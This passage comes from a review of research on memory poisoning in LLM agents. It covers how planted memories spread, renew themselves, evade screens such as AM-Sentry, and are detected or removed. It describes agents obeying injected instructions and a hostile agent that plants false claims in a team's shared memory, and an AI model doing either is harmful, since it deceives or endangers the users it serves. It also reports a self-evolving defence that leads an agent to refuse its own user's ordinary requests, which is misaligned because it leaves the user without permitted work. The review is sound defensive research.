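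In the hardest test for the adversary, the researchers filled the memory with ordinary conversation before the first task. The 31 trajectories in this test had an average of 48 sessions of such history, about 500 messages in all. The table compares the same mixed tasks without and with that history.

| Memory system | Retrieved (%) | Reach per task (%) | Reach per run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 → 38.0 | 8.2 → 4.7 | 46.8 → 31.5 |
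| Graphiti | 13.2 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 25.0 → 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 → 7.9 | 14.3 → 0.0 | 37.9 → 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 → 19.4 | 6.4 → 2.6 | 32.3 → 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 → 44.2 | 8.4 → 5.3 | 60.5 → 45.2 |

With the history added, Letta's reach per task fell from the highest to zero. Yang and colleagues think that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core notes, which kept the hostile text out. In A-MEM and Memora, the history made the planted text harder to find, but once either system had retrieved it, the agent acted on it 11% to 12% of the time with or without the history. Sceptics expect this crowding-out based on the health-records study, and here it occurred in realistic memory systems.

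Memora's plant affected only 5.3% of later tasks but still affected 45% of runs, because each run contains many tasks. The 31 trajectories, each tried with four goals, make 124 runs with about 2,600 later tasks, or about 21 per run. The agent did what the adversary wanted in roughly 138 of those tasks, spread over 56 runs, an average of two or three per affected run. If every task had carried an independent 5.3% risk, about 59% of runs would have included at least one success. The actual figure is lower because the successes were somewhat concentrated in certain runs.

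The relevant figure depends on what the adversary wants. A thief needs only one transfer, so the 45% is the relevant risk. A firm that wants an assistant to favour it every time would care more about the 5.3%, and by that measure the planted memory's effect had mostly faded. These results therefore support the sceptics more on lasting beliefs than on single harmful actions.

### An agent's own record as precedent

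Ana's assistant put Norvane's price at the top of a list, and the memory manager then noted that Ana compares hotels through Norvane. *MemoryDojo* would count that new note as propagation. Each system writes new entries from a record of the session, and *MemoryDojo* left retrieved memories out of that record so that a system could not simply copy its old notes into new ones. Old material could reach a new note only through something that happened in the session, such as the agent's messages or actions.

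Propagation was still common. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved hostile material retrieved at least one later copy. With the improved text, the range was 37% to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries together can make an instruction look like an established requirement or precedent. But the improved text also made agents obey more often, and each time an agent obeys, it can leave a new record. The extra copies may therefore result from the plant's greater influence rather than cause it.

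Some agents save successful work to imitate later. *MemoryGraft* exploits one of these, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, which retrieves past tasks as examples and stores each new task it judges successful. In the attack, the agent reads a hostile document and runs code in it that builds a store of 110 task records. Ten of these falsely present an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a data check, as a proven method. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent made 48 retrievals, 23 of which returned a false record. The false records therefore made up 9% of the store but 48% of the examples retrieved.

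In principle, the bad records could multiply without further help from the adversary, because an agent that copied the shortcut and judged the result a success would save its own work as another example. But the published figures count only what the agent retrieved, so they don't show how often it took the shortcut or whether new bad records followed. The researchers wrote the records and the test requests themselves, and acknowledge that the set was small.

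*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) gives better evidence that a record of success makes a false claim more convincing. Three agents discussed multiple-choice questions over two rounds and then voted. When the team answered correctly, the system saved the whole discussion in a shared memory. One agent was secretly hostile. It helped the team answer earlier questions correctly, but also added a false claim about a later question, so the system stored that claim as part of a successful discussion.

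The table shows how often the team switched to the adversary's wrong answer on questions it would otherwise have got right. All the agents used GPT-5.4 nano.

| Questions | Claim made only in the current discussion (%) | Poisoned records only, hostile agent absent (%) | Poisoned records and hostile agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning across many subjects | 3.6 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 18.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
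| Medical exams | 11.9 | 49.3 | 79.1 |

Teammates usually rejected the claim when one agent stated it to them directly, but often accepted it when it appeared in the record of a past success. The effect was weakest on the reasoning questions, where agents could work out the answer for themselves. Ahn and Chang point out that a correct team answer doesn't mean everything the agents said while reaching it was true.

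Some of the difference may have other causes. The hostile agent could plant its claim in three earlier discussions, so the team sometimes read several copies. Teammates also read the records before giving their first answers, but heard the hostile agent only afterwards. The result also changed when the team used G-Memory, a more selective memory that organises past work and supplies only one full discussion. Poisoned records alone then changed 13.9% of answers about misconceptions, compared with 25.3% when the hostile agent made the claim directly.

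Ahn and Chang also measured confidence, using the open model Gemma 4 31B. After reading poisoned records, and before the hostile agent had spoken, the other agents gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.61. When the hostile agent made the claim without a supporting record, the average was 0.03. The difference is a clear shift in stated belief by the definition Geng and colleagues use. But some of the published examples, from GPT-5.4 nano, look more like deference. In one, an agent correctly calculates a price of $4,210.78 and then chooses $4,738.42 because the stored guidance seems to apply.

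### Topping up the supply

A planted memory can also last because the agent keeps returning to its source. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, studied a planted instruction that sends the agent back to the adversary's web page during later tasks. As long as the adversary keeps the page online, the agent reads it and stores the instruction again, so the memory stays recent.

The first test of the self-renewing instruction used agents whose memory holds the most recent text and drops the oldest. Newer text pushed out ordinary injected instructions, but the self-renewing one remained after all 20 unrelated tasks. In an agent with a searchable store of 3,000 entries, the attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When that agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious.

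The second result depends on heavy exposure. Before the test began, the agent with the searchable store had done 300 tasks designed to lead it to the hostile page, whereas most other studies use a single email or web page. The renewal also depends on the agent being able to reach the page again.

How the agent wrote its notes mattered more than the instruction's ability to renew itself. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its history word for word. Success fell to about 12% when the agent saved its own reflections on each task, and to between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. Summarising evidently removed much of the hostile text as noise. Yang, He and colleagues don't regard this as a defence, because an instruction that survives the summary may become one of the agent's permanent rules.

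None of these studies shows whether planting a belief repeatedly makes an assistant steadily more confident in it. *MemoryDojo* leaves repeated planting to future work. *Zombie Agents* uses many exposures but doesn't compare them with a single exposure. Ahn and Chang let the hostile agent poison between one and four earlier discussions. On every set of questions, the attack succeeded more often as the number rose to three. At four, its success barely changed for misconceptions and fell for medicine. They attribute the rise to a better chance that the team would store and retrieve a relevant record, which extra attempts can provide without any belief building up.

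### Deleting the memory and what came from it

If Ana found the note that she was considering Norvane, she would probably delete it and think she had solved the problem, but the note that she compares hotels through Norvane would still be there.

Even a recently planted memory is difficult to remove cleanly. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. When a hostile memory had taken hold, they asked the agent to repair its memory store. The repair succeeded in 56% of cases, meaning that the agent removed or corrected the hostile content without losing any of the legitimate memories that the case required. Some agents may therefore have failed because they deleted too much. Changing only the memory system altered the success rate by up to 41 percentage points.

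Chen and colleagues tested each repair on a copy of the store taken just after the hostile write, before any later session had produced notes based on that write. The 56% is therefore probably optimistic for a plant that a user discovers weeks later. *MemoryDojo* gives a rough idea of the difference, although its experiments didn't include deletion. In up to 63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile material, deleting only the original entries just before the session would have left a later copy available.

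*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of deletion, though it involved no adversary. It studied an agent that writes down reusable skills after each round of tasks and consults them in the next. Performance on a set of difficult computer tasks improved until the third round, then declined, ending only 2 percentage points above the first. Some of the skills were faulty, and the agent had drawn on them when writing new ones. When the researchers removed the faulty skills identified as the source, the agent recovered only 17% of the lost performance. The flawed reasoning remained in later skills that never mentioned the originals.

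Lin and colleagues add that removing all the descendants along with the source skills recovered more of the loss, but not all of it. That comparison relied on perfect knowledge of which skills descended from which. According to Shang and colleagues, ordinary skill libraries don't record what the agent was reading when it wrote a new skill. Tools that trace a bad answer to the memory responsible could help find the first faulty entry, but finding its descendants would still require a record of what was derived from it.

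The result may not carry over exactly to planted beliefs. A skill is a method that an agent applies to many tasks, so a flaw in it has more chances to spread than a false note about one booking firm. The faults also arose by accident, whereas an adversary could word a memory so that the agent would copy it. The final test had only 25 tasks, so the 17% is a rough figure.

Even with complete records, removing every descendant of a source can delete much of what the system has stored. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that lists everything the model had access to when it wrote each memory. Deleting a source then makes all its listed descendants unreadable, including any that didn't use it. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages removed 73% of the derived memories when the system summarised whole sessions. The score for answering questions from memory fell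 from 27.8 to 13.8 before the system rebuilt any of its notes. When the system wrote its notes from four messages at a time, the same deletion removed 3.8% of them, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

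## Whether to check a memory's source or watch its effects

Most proposed defences try to act before a planted memory does harm, because it is so hard to remove the memory along with everything derived from it. Some control what an assistant stores and how far it trusts each entry. This is the obvious remedy if planted memories are prompt injection that outlasts the session, and it could also stop an assistant from counting five notes from one page as five pieces of evidence. Other defences monitor how stored entries affect the assistant's actions. They suit cases where several acceptable notes can together lead to a bad conclusion, since checking each note by itself would find nothing wrong.

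### Telling the model what not to save

The easiest control to add is an instruction to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four prompt-based defences on their six models, each with a memory tool. The first, the simple instruction, told the model not to save memories when prompted to by outside material. The second, the optimised instruction, was the same instruction after an automated search had repeatedly rewritten it to withstand evasive attacks. The third put markers around outside text and reminded the model not to save anything between them. The fourth combined these markers with the simple instruction.

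The researchers then simulated an adversary responding to the defence by repeating the search that had produced their attack text, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table shows the percentage of behaviour memories that each model stored. Where there are two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second for the adapted one. "None" means that neither attack planted a memory.

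| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Optimised instruction | Markers | Markers and simple instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | None | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | None | None | None | 0.0 / 0.2 |
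| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The optimised instruction seemed to work almost perfectly until the adversary adapted. The share of planted memories that Kimi stored then rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, and for memories about actions it rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. Markers held up much better on Kimi. Each of the four defences left at least one model storing more than 60% of planted memories, so a vendor can't choose a defence based on another vendor's results.

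The adapted attack did worse than the original in seven of the 24 combinations, so the search sometimes missed a better attack that already existed. A persistent adversary might therefore do better than these results.

With either the simple or the optimised instruction, the models still saved what a user directly asked them to save. But many useful memories come from remarks the user makes in passing, and a test of direct requests doesn't show whether the assistant would still save those.

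Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to detect the attack text. A separate model scanned documents before the assistant read them, and its top score for locating the hostile passages was above 0.96 out of 1. A second detector used the numbers a model computes as it reads. With as few as 125 training documents, it ranked a hostile document above a harmless one more than 95% of the time. The company that runs the model can use this second method, but a developer who rents the model usually can't, because the method requires access to the model's internals.

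### Scoring an entry before saving it

GhostWriter plants memories through emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email tells an office assistant that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address and later sends messages meant for the colleague to the attacker. Torres and colleagues tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each holding memories from a simulated working week, and ran each system with four models.

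When asked to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4 mini caught 85% of the versions of the email that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. An existing detector trained to find prompt injection caught none of either kind.

The researchers therefore built AM-Sentry, which judges where an entry came from and what it could do as well as how it is worded. Its middle setting has a model score each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how useful it is (u), how reliable the information is (r), how far its origin can be trusted (o), and how close it is to an instruction (t). Two formulas then combine the scores:

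usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

AM-Sentry saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An order in an email from an untrusted sender has t = 1.0 and o = 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and AM-Sentry rejects it. But the guidelines give contact information a t of only 0.1, so the false address from the same sender has a vulnerability of 0.08. Its usefulness can reach 0.6 even with a reliability score of zero, so AM-Sentry can save it. In the tests, this setting still let in at least 70% of the planted memories with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

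AM-Sentry's strictest setting uses a seven-item checklist, which includes whether the entry contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. It rejects outright anything that could redirect messages, leak information or enable unauthorised actions. A second model then checks whether any hostile text has manipulated the first. AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval, dropping those that are irrelevant, contain orders, contradict trusted information, or come from an untrusted source and can't be verified.

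The strictest setting cut the share of GhostWriter's memories that agents stored from about 98% to 15% on average for three of the models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, couldn't apply the checklist reliably and still stored 77%. With the retrieval screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three larger models and 20% on Llama, compared with about 60% overall without a defence. The agents remained nearly as good at answering questions about the working week, except that Llama also blocked many legitimate memories.

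Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and the adversary in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry. The optimised instruction lost most of its effect on Kimi once the adversary adapted, so the 12% may not hold against an adaptive adversary either.

### How a label gets lost

AM-Sentry's scores depend on knowing where an entry came from, but many systems lose that information between sessions. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that produced business reports together. The first looked up company policies, the second summarised them, and the third wrote the report. All three shared a document store, where the system saved their output after each session. The researchers uploaded documents that looked like compliance policies, and these led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited.

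They first tested FIDES, an earlier defence that labels outside text and tracks it while the agents work, but keeps the labels only for the current session. In 101 of 110 tests the label had disappeared by the next session, and the attack succeeded in all 101. The researchers then stored an "external" label with the document and had the system strip directives from any document with that label. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks and took only two changes to the code.

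But labelling a document's source doesn't protect against a summary of it. Suppose an agent reads an external document in one session and repeats its false rule in a report. The system saves the report as the company's own work, so in the next session an agent finds the rule in a document labelled as internal. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't prevent this. Merging memories creates the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that a memory system can rewrite a harmless entry so that it includes planted content, which would then carry the entry's old label.

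One answer is to trust each summary only as much as the least trusted text that went into it. This is safe, but more and more notes end up labelled untrusted. For example, if 30% of sessions include some outside text and a note draws on five sessions chosen independently, the chance that the note contains only trusted material is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An assistant that ignored untrusted notes would soon have little memory left to use. Smaller notes with separate sources would keep more of the memory usable, for the same reason that they made deletion less destructive in Lin and colleagues' tests.

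### Accurate labels on misleading memories

Even a complete record of sources shows only who supplied a claim. GhostWriter's possible adversaries include employees and contractors, who know the names and projects that make a false message convincing. AM-Sentry's middle setting gives an internal email an origin score of 0.8, so an order from a dishonest colleague has a vulnerability of 0.2 and passes easily. An email from an honest colleague who is mistaken would get the same score.

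Asking the user can catch some of these cases. According to TechRadar, Forcepoint proposes that agents store each memory's source, flag contradictions, and hold new entries until the user confirms them. If Ana's assistant asked whether she was considering Norvane, she would say no, because she has never heard of it. She would be much less able to check a claim that her employer had added Norvane to its list of approved firms. And if the assistant asked her to confirm every note, she might soon stop reading them.

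Memories that come from the user can also cause problems. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* examines assistants that store a user's real traits, such as impatience or care with money. In 105 scenarios across seven professional fields, these traits influenced the actions of seven leading models in situations where they didn't apply. For example, someone who likes cheap flights may not want the cheapest medical test. A source check would accept the stored preference, and the user would confirm it if asked, so the error appears only when the assistant uses it.

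### Replaying an action without one memory

*DriftGuard*, published in November 2026, looks for memories that change what an agent does. It gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One is oddly worded but harmless. Another looks routine but supplies the adversary's payment address. A filter that judged the wording would probably remove the first instead of the second.

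To find the harmful memory, the researchers stop the agent just before it acts and save its state. They let it finish the task normally. Then they return to the saved state, have a language model remove the suspected harmful content from one memory while keeping its useful facts, and let the agent finish again. The tools, settings and other memories stay the same, so any difference between the two runs should come from that memory. They repeat this for each memory the agent has retrieved.

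The comparison produces four yes-or-no answers:

| Question | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did the next action change? | The agent chooses a different tool, different details or a different order of steps |
| Did the attack stop? | It succeeded with the original memory and fails with the cleaned one |
| Did a rule violation stop? | It occurred with the original memory and doesn't with the cleaned one |
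| Did the task recover? | It failed with the original memory and succeeds with the cleaned one |

Agents don't always behave the same way twice, so the researchers run each comparison three times and take the majority answer. With four retrieved memories, each action requires 12 altered runs in addition to the normal ones. This is far too slow for an assistant with a user waiting, and the researchers do it only to produce training data.

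They then train a fairly small model to predict the four answers from what is known before the agent acts: the user's request, the history so far, the memory in question, and the other memories. This predictor gives each memory four probabilities, and DriftGuard uses the highest as the memory's risk. If the risk reaches a threshold, a language model cleans the memory before the agent sees it. The thresholds were low, between 3% and 9%, so DriftGuard cleaned many memories that were probably harmless by its own estimate.

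The next table uses a benchmark called Mem2ActBench to compare defences against an attack based on the sleeper memories of Pulipaka and colleagues. The researchers measured the added time and text on a separate set of 100 tasks. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Added time per task (seconds) | Added tokens per task |
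|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SMSR | 52.7 | 24.3 | 17.2 | 1,842 |
| A language model inspects each memory | 13.9 | 39.5 | 8.5 | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard, which compares related memories | 11.7 | 42.7 | 6.2 | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3.3 | 56.1 | 1.5 | 986 |

Across three attacks and three benchmarks, DriftGuard reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%. About 80% of the added time went on cleaning memories and the rest on predicting their risk. Replaying the actions during use instead of predicting the result would have taken roughly 20 times as long. The comparison includes no runs without an attack, so it is unclear how many of the remaining task failures the defence itself caused.

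The predictor is less accurate than readers might infer from these results. On the hardest detection benchmark, with an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful. If DriftGuard's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, it catches 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 retrieved memories, it would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones, and miss 18 harmful ones. False alarms do less damage here than in a system that deletes what it flags, because DriftGuard rewrites flagged memories and is supposed to preserve the useful facts. But when the researchers set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed.

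Detection became much worse when the researchers hid the task history from the predictor, and worse still when they shuffled it. This supports the case for watching a memory's effects, since the same entry can be harmless for one task and harmful for another. A source check made when the entry arrives can't take later tasks into account.

### When several memories act together

DriftGuard learns from replays that change one memory at a time, and its designers acknowledge that these don't capture interactions between memories. How much this matters depends on whether the planted memories each contribute a different part or repeat the same content, which the removal test in *MemPoison* measured.

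The three notes that together make Norvane look like an approved firm are pieces, so all three would come under suspicion, including the true one about the employer's reimbursement rules. If the notes were copies instead, the replay would show no change for any of them, and DriftGuard's training data would record them all as harmless.

A second test could catch copies by starting with no memories and adding each one alone, instead of removing one from the full set. A copy would cause harm by itself. But both tests together would still miss a belief that takes several notes to build up. In the earlier calculation, five notes from the same page raised the assistant's confidence in Norvane from 5% to 93%. Suppose the assistant books through Norvane once its confidence passes 50%, which takes three notes. If the system removes one of the five, confidence is still 81% and the assistant books anyway.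 With one note alone, confidence is 14%, so the assistant doesn't book.

| How the notes work | Remove one from the full set | Start with none and add one |
|---|---|---|
| The attack needs every note | Harm stops | No harm |
| Any one note is enough | Harm continues | Harm appears |
| Any three of five are enough | Harm continues | No harm |

The case in the last row matters most for gradual steering. A test that measured the assistant's confidence could detect the fall from 93% to 81%, but DriftGuard's four questions cover only changes in actions and outcomes.

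Testing every combination would solve the problem but require an impractical number of replays. Four memories have 15 possible combinations, and 20 memories, the most that Mem0 retrieved in *MemoryDojo*, have more than a million. Removing all the notes from one source together would require fewer replays. For Ana, a single replay without the five Norvane notes would bring the assistant's confidence back to 5%. But the system could do this only if it had recorded where the notes came from. Otherwise, it could group notes by subject, but it would then also remove any genuine notes about Norvane.

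After harm has occurred, *MemAudit* (2026) combines an estimate of how much each memory influenced the bad outcome with a check for memories that fit oddly with the rest of the store. The second check might find a cluster of copies that the first misses, but it would have less to compare them with if Ana had no other memories about booking firms.

### Changes too slow for a single check

A University of Calgary study suggests that how long a defence watches an agent matters as much as what it measures. The researchers simulated 2,614 attacks of four types: slow drift, chain poisoning, policy rewriting and backdoor triggers. They followed each agent over time instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. One of them writes in Homeland Security News Wire that agents under some attacks looked normal for much of an interaction, and that backdoor triggers, like slow drift, could escape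 checks of individual steps. The researcher doesn't say how often this happened, so the article is evidence that slow attacks can escape such checks, but not of how large the risk is.

In the Norvane calculation, an attack could escape detection by raising the assistant's confidence gradually. As the five notes arrive, confidence rises by 9, 18, 27, 22 and 12 percentage points. An alarm that required a jump of 30 points between sessions would never sound, although the total rise is 88 points. Comparing each session with a fixed starting point would catch the change, but it would also set off the alarm whenever Ana really changed her mind, unless the system could identify which changes came from her.

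DriftGuard runs each replay to the end of the task, so it can detect harm that appears several steps after the agent reads a memory. But each replay covers only one task, so it could miss harm from a new note the agent writes during that task, which might not appear until weeks later.

Other monitors look at the pattern of an agent's behaviour without replaying it. In *MIND*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that models reading poisoned memories gave less and less attention to the user's original request. They trained a small detector to compare each step with that request, and it cut the attack's success by more than half on one set of questions. The detector should work best when the planted memory pulls the agent away from its task. An agent that books Ana's flight through Norvane is still doing what she asked, so such a detector may find little difference between the agent's steps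 and her request.

Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, uses the order of an agent's tool calls to detect memory poisoning. Agents that leaked email because of a planted address had to look up a stored fact before sending the message, and this sequence set them apart from agents that didn't leak. The sequence is easy to monitor when the lookup is visible, but a product that puts every memory in the model's context has no lookup to record. An agent that checks a genuine address before sending an email would follow the same sequence.

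### Blaming the model

If a planted memory goes unnoticed until it does harm, investigators may look for the cause in the wrong place. Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap. In their example, a company finds customer identifiers in its board reports and retrains the model, but the problem returns because the planted false policy is still in the memory store.

One study tested three published methods for tracing an agent's failures on 64 cases in which a planted document had certainly caused harm. One method attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases, another identified the cause correctly in half of them, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The study's summary mentions only the first result, which makes diagnosis look more hopeless than the full results do. All three methods worked from records of the agents' actions.

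The researchers also prove that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same record as a sound model with a poisoned one, so an investigator can't always tell them apart from behaviour alone. An investigator who can open the memory store doesn't have this limitation. The researchers examined an agent's written reasoning in 65 cases, and in 59 of them the agent had cited the planted document as its authority. The safety filters missed this because they read only the finished report. Reading the reasoning would have given an investigator a good clue, although the document looked like an ordinary policy and might have passed a quick inspection.

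Ahad and colleagues' method resembles DriftGuard's replays but runs after harm has occurred. It removes stored documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the agents each time until the harm stops. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In the three failures, the model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed because it had learned to do so from earlier reports in the store.

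They also built a monitor that flags documents the agents retrieve for unusually varied questions. An adversary could evade it by planting several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent. Finding those documents afterwards would again require testing them in combination.

### What caution costs

An assistant that never updated its beliefs would be immune to planted memories, but it would also be useless as an assistant with memory. Colleagues change their email addresses, and a true message about a new address can look exactly like GhostWriter's false one. A filter that checks only the message and its sender has to treat both the same way.

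Suppose one in every 100 such messages is false. If ignoring a true update costs €10 in delays and acting on the false one costs €500, rejecting all 100 costs €990 and accepting them all costs €500, so the assistant should accept them. But if the false address would receive a €50,000 invoice payment, the assistant should reject them. When the message arrives, the assistant usually doesn't know what it will later use the address for, so it can make sense to save the address with its source, use it for a lunch invitation, and ask the user before sending anything valuable.

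A defence can also disrupt legitimate use more in one setting than in another. A-MemGuard came second in DriftGuard's tests, where it raised the number of completed tasks. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, it blocked eight out of ten legitimate policy documents and still missed half of the planted ones. Policies tell people what they must do, so a detector that looks for commands will tend to reject them. A company that stored such documents would probably switch the defence off.

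### Defences that learn the wrong lesson

Some defences write their own rules after each attack, which gives them a memory that an adversary can influence. Noor and Jiang (2026) tested one such defence, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. When an agent does something harmful, one model judges what went wrong and another writes a rule to prevent it. Later sessions retrieve the rule.

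In the experiment, hidden text told an agent in a workplace chat system to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly recognised the attack. But SED often wrote a rule that was too broad, treating adding people to a channel as dangerous when the danger was in following instructions from untrusted text. The agent then refused its own user's ordinary requests to invite people.

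After a single such episode, an agent running a Nemotron model completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests of this kind (36%), down from all 50 before it. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. It still did unrelated tasks perfectly, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts, so a vendor that measured only blocked attacks would have concluded that SED was working. Later harmless use raised the success rate on the legitimate requests to between 60% and 65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

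Noor and Jiang tried two fixes and compared each with the 52% batch. Showing SED a similar legitimate request when it wrote the rule raised success to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests, and narrowing any that blocked them, raised it to 88%. With a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, success rose from 44% to 72% with the first fix and to 60% with the second. The agent still refused some requests even when the rule contained the right exception, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

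SED could also make this mistake without an adversary. Its judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague from the same company, as harmful. SED could then write a restrictive rule based on the false alarm. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happened.

More direct attempts to corrupt SED did not work reliably. It ignored forged records of successful attacks, and flooding its memory didn't push out the useful rules. The attack that did work also depends on an agent that acts on the first hidden message. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 ignored that message every time, so SED had no attack to learn from.
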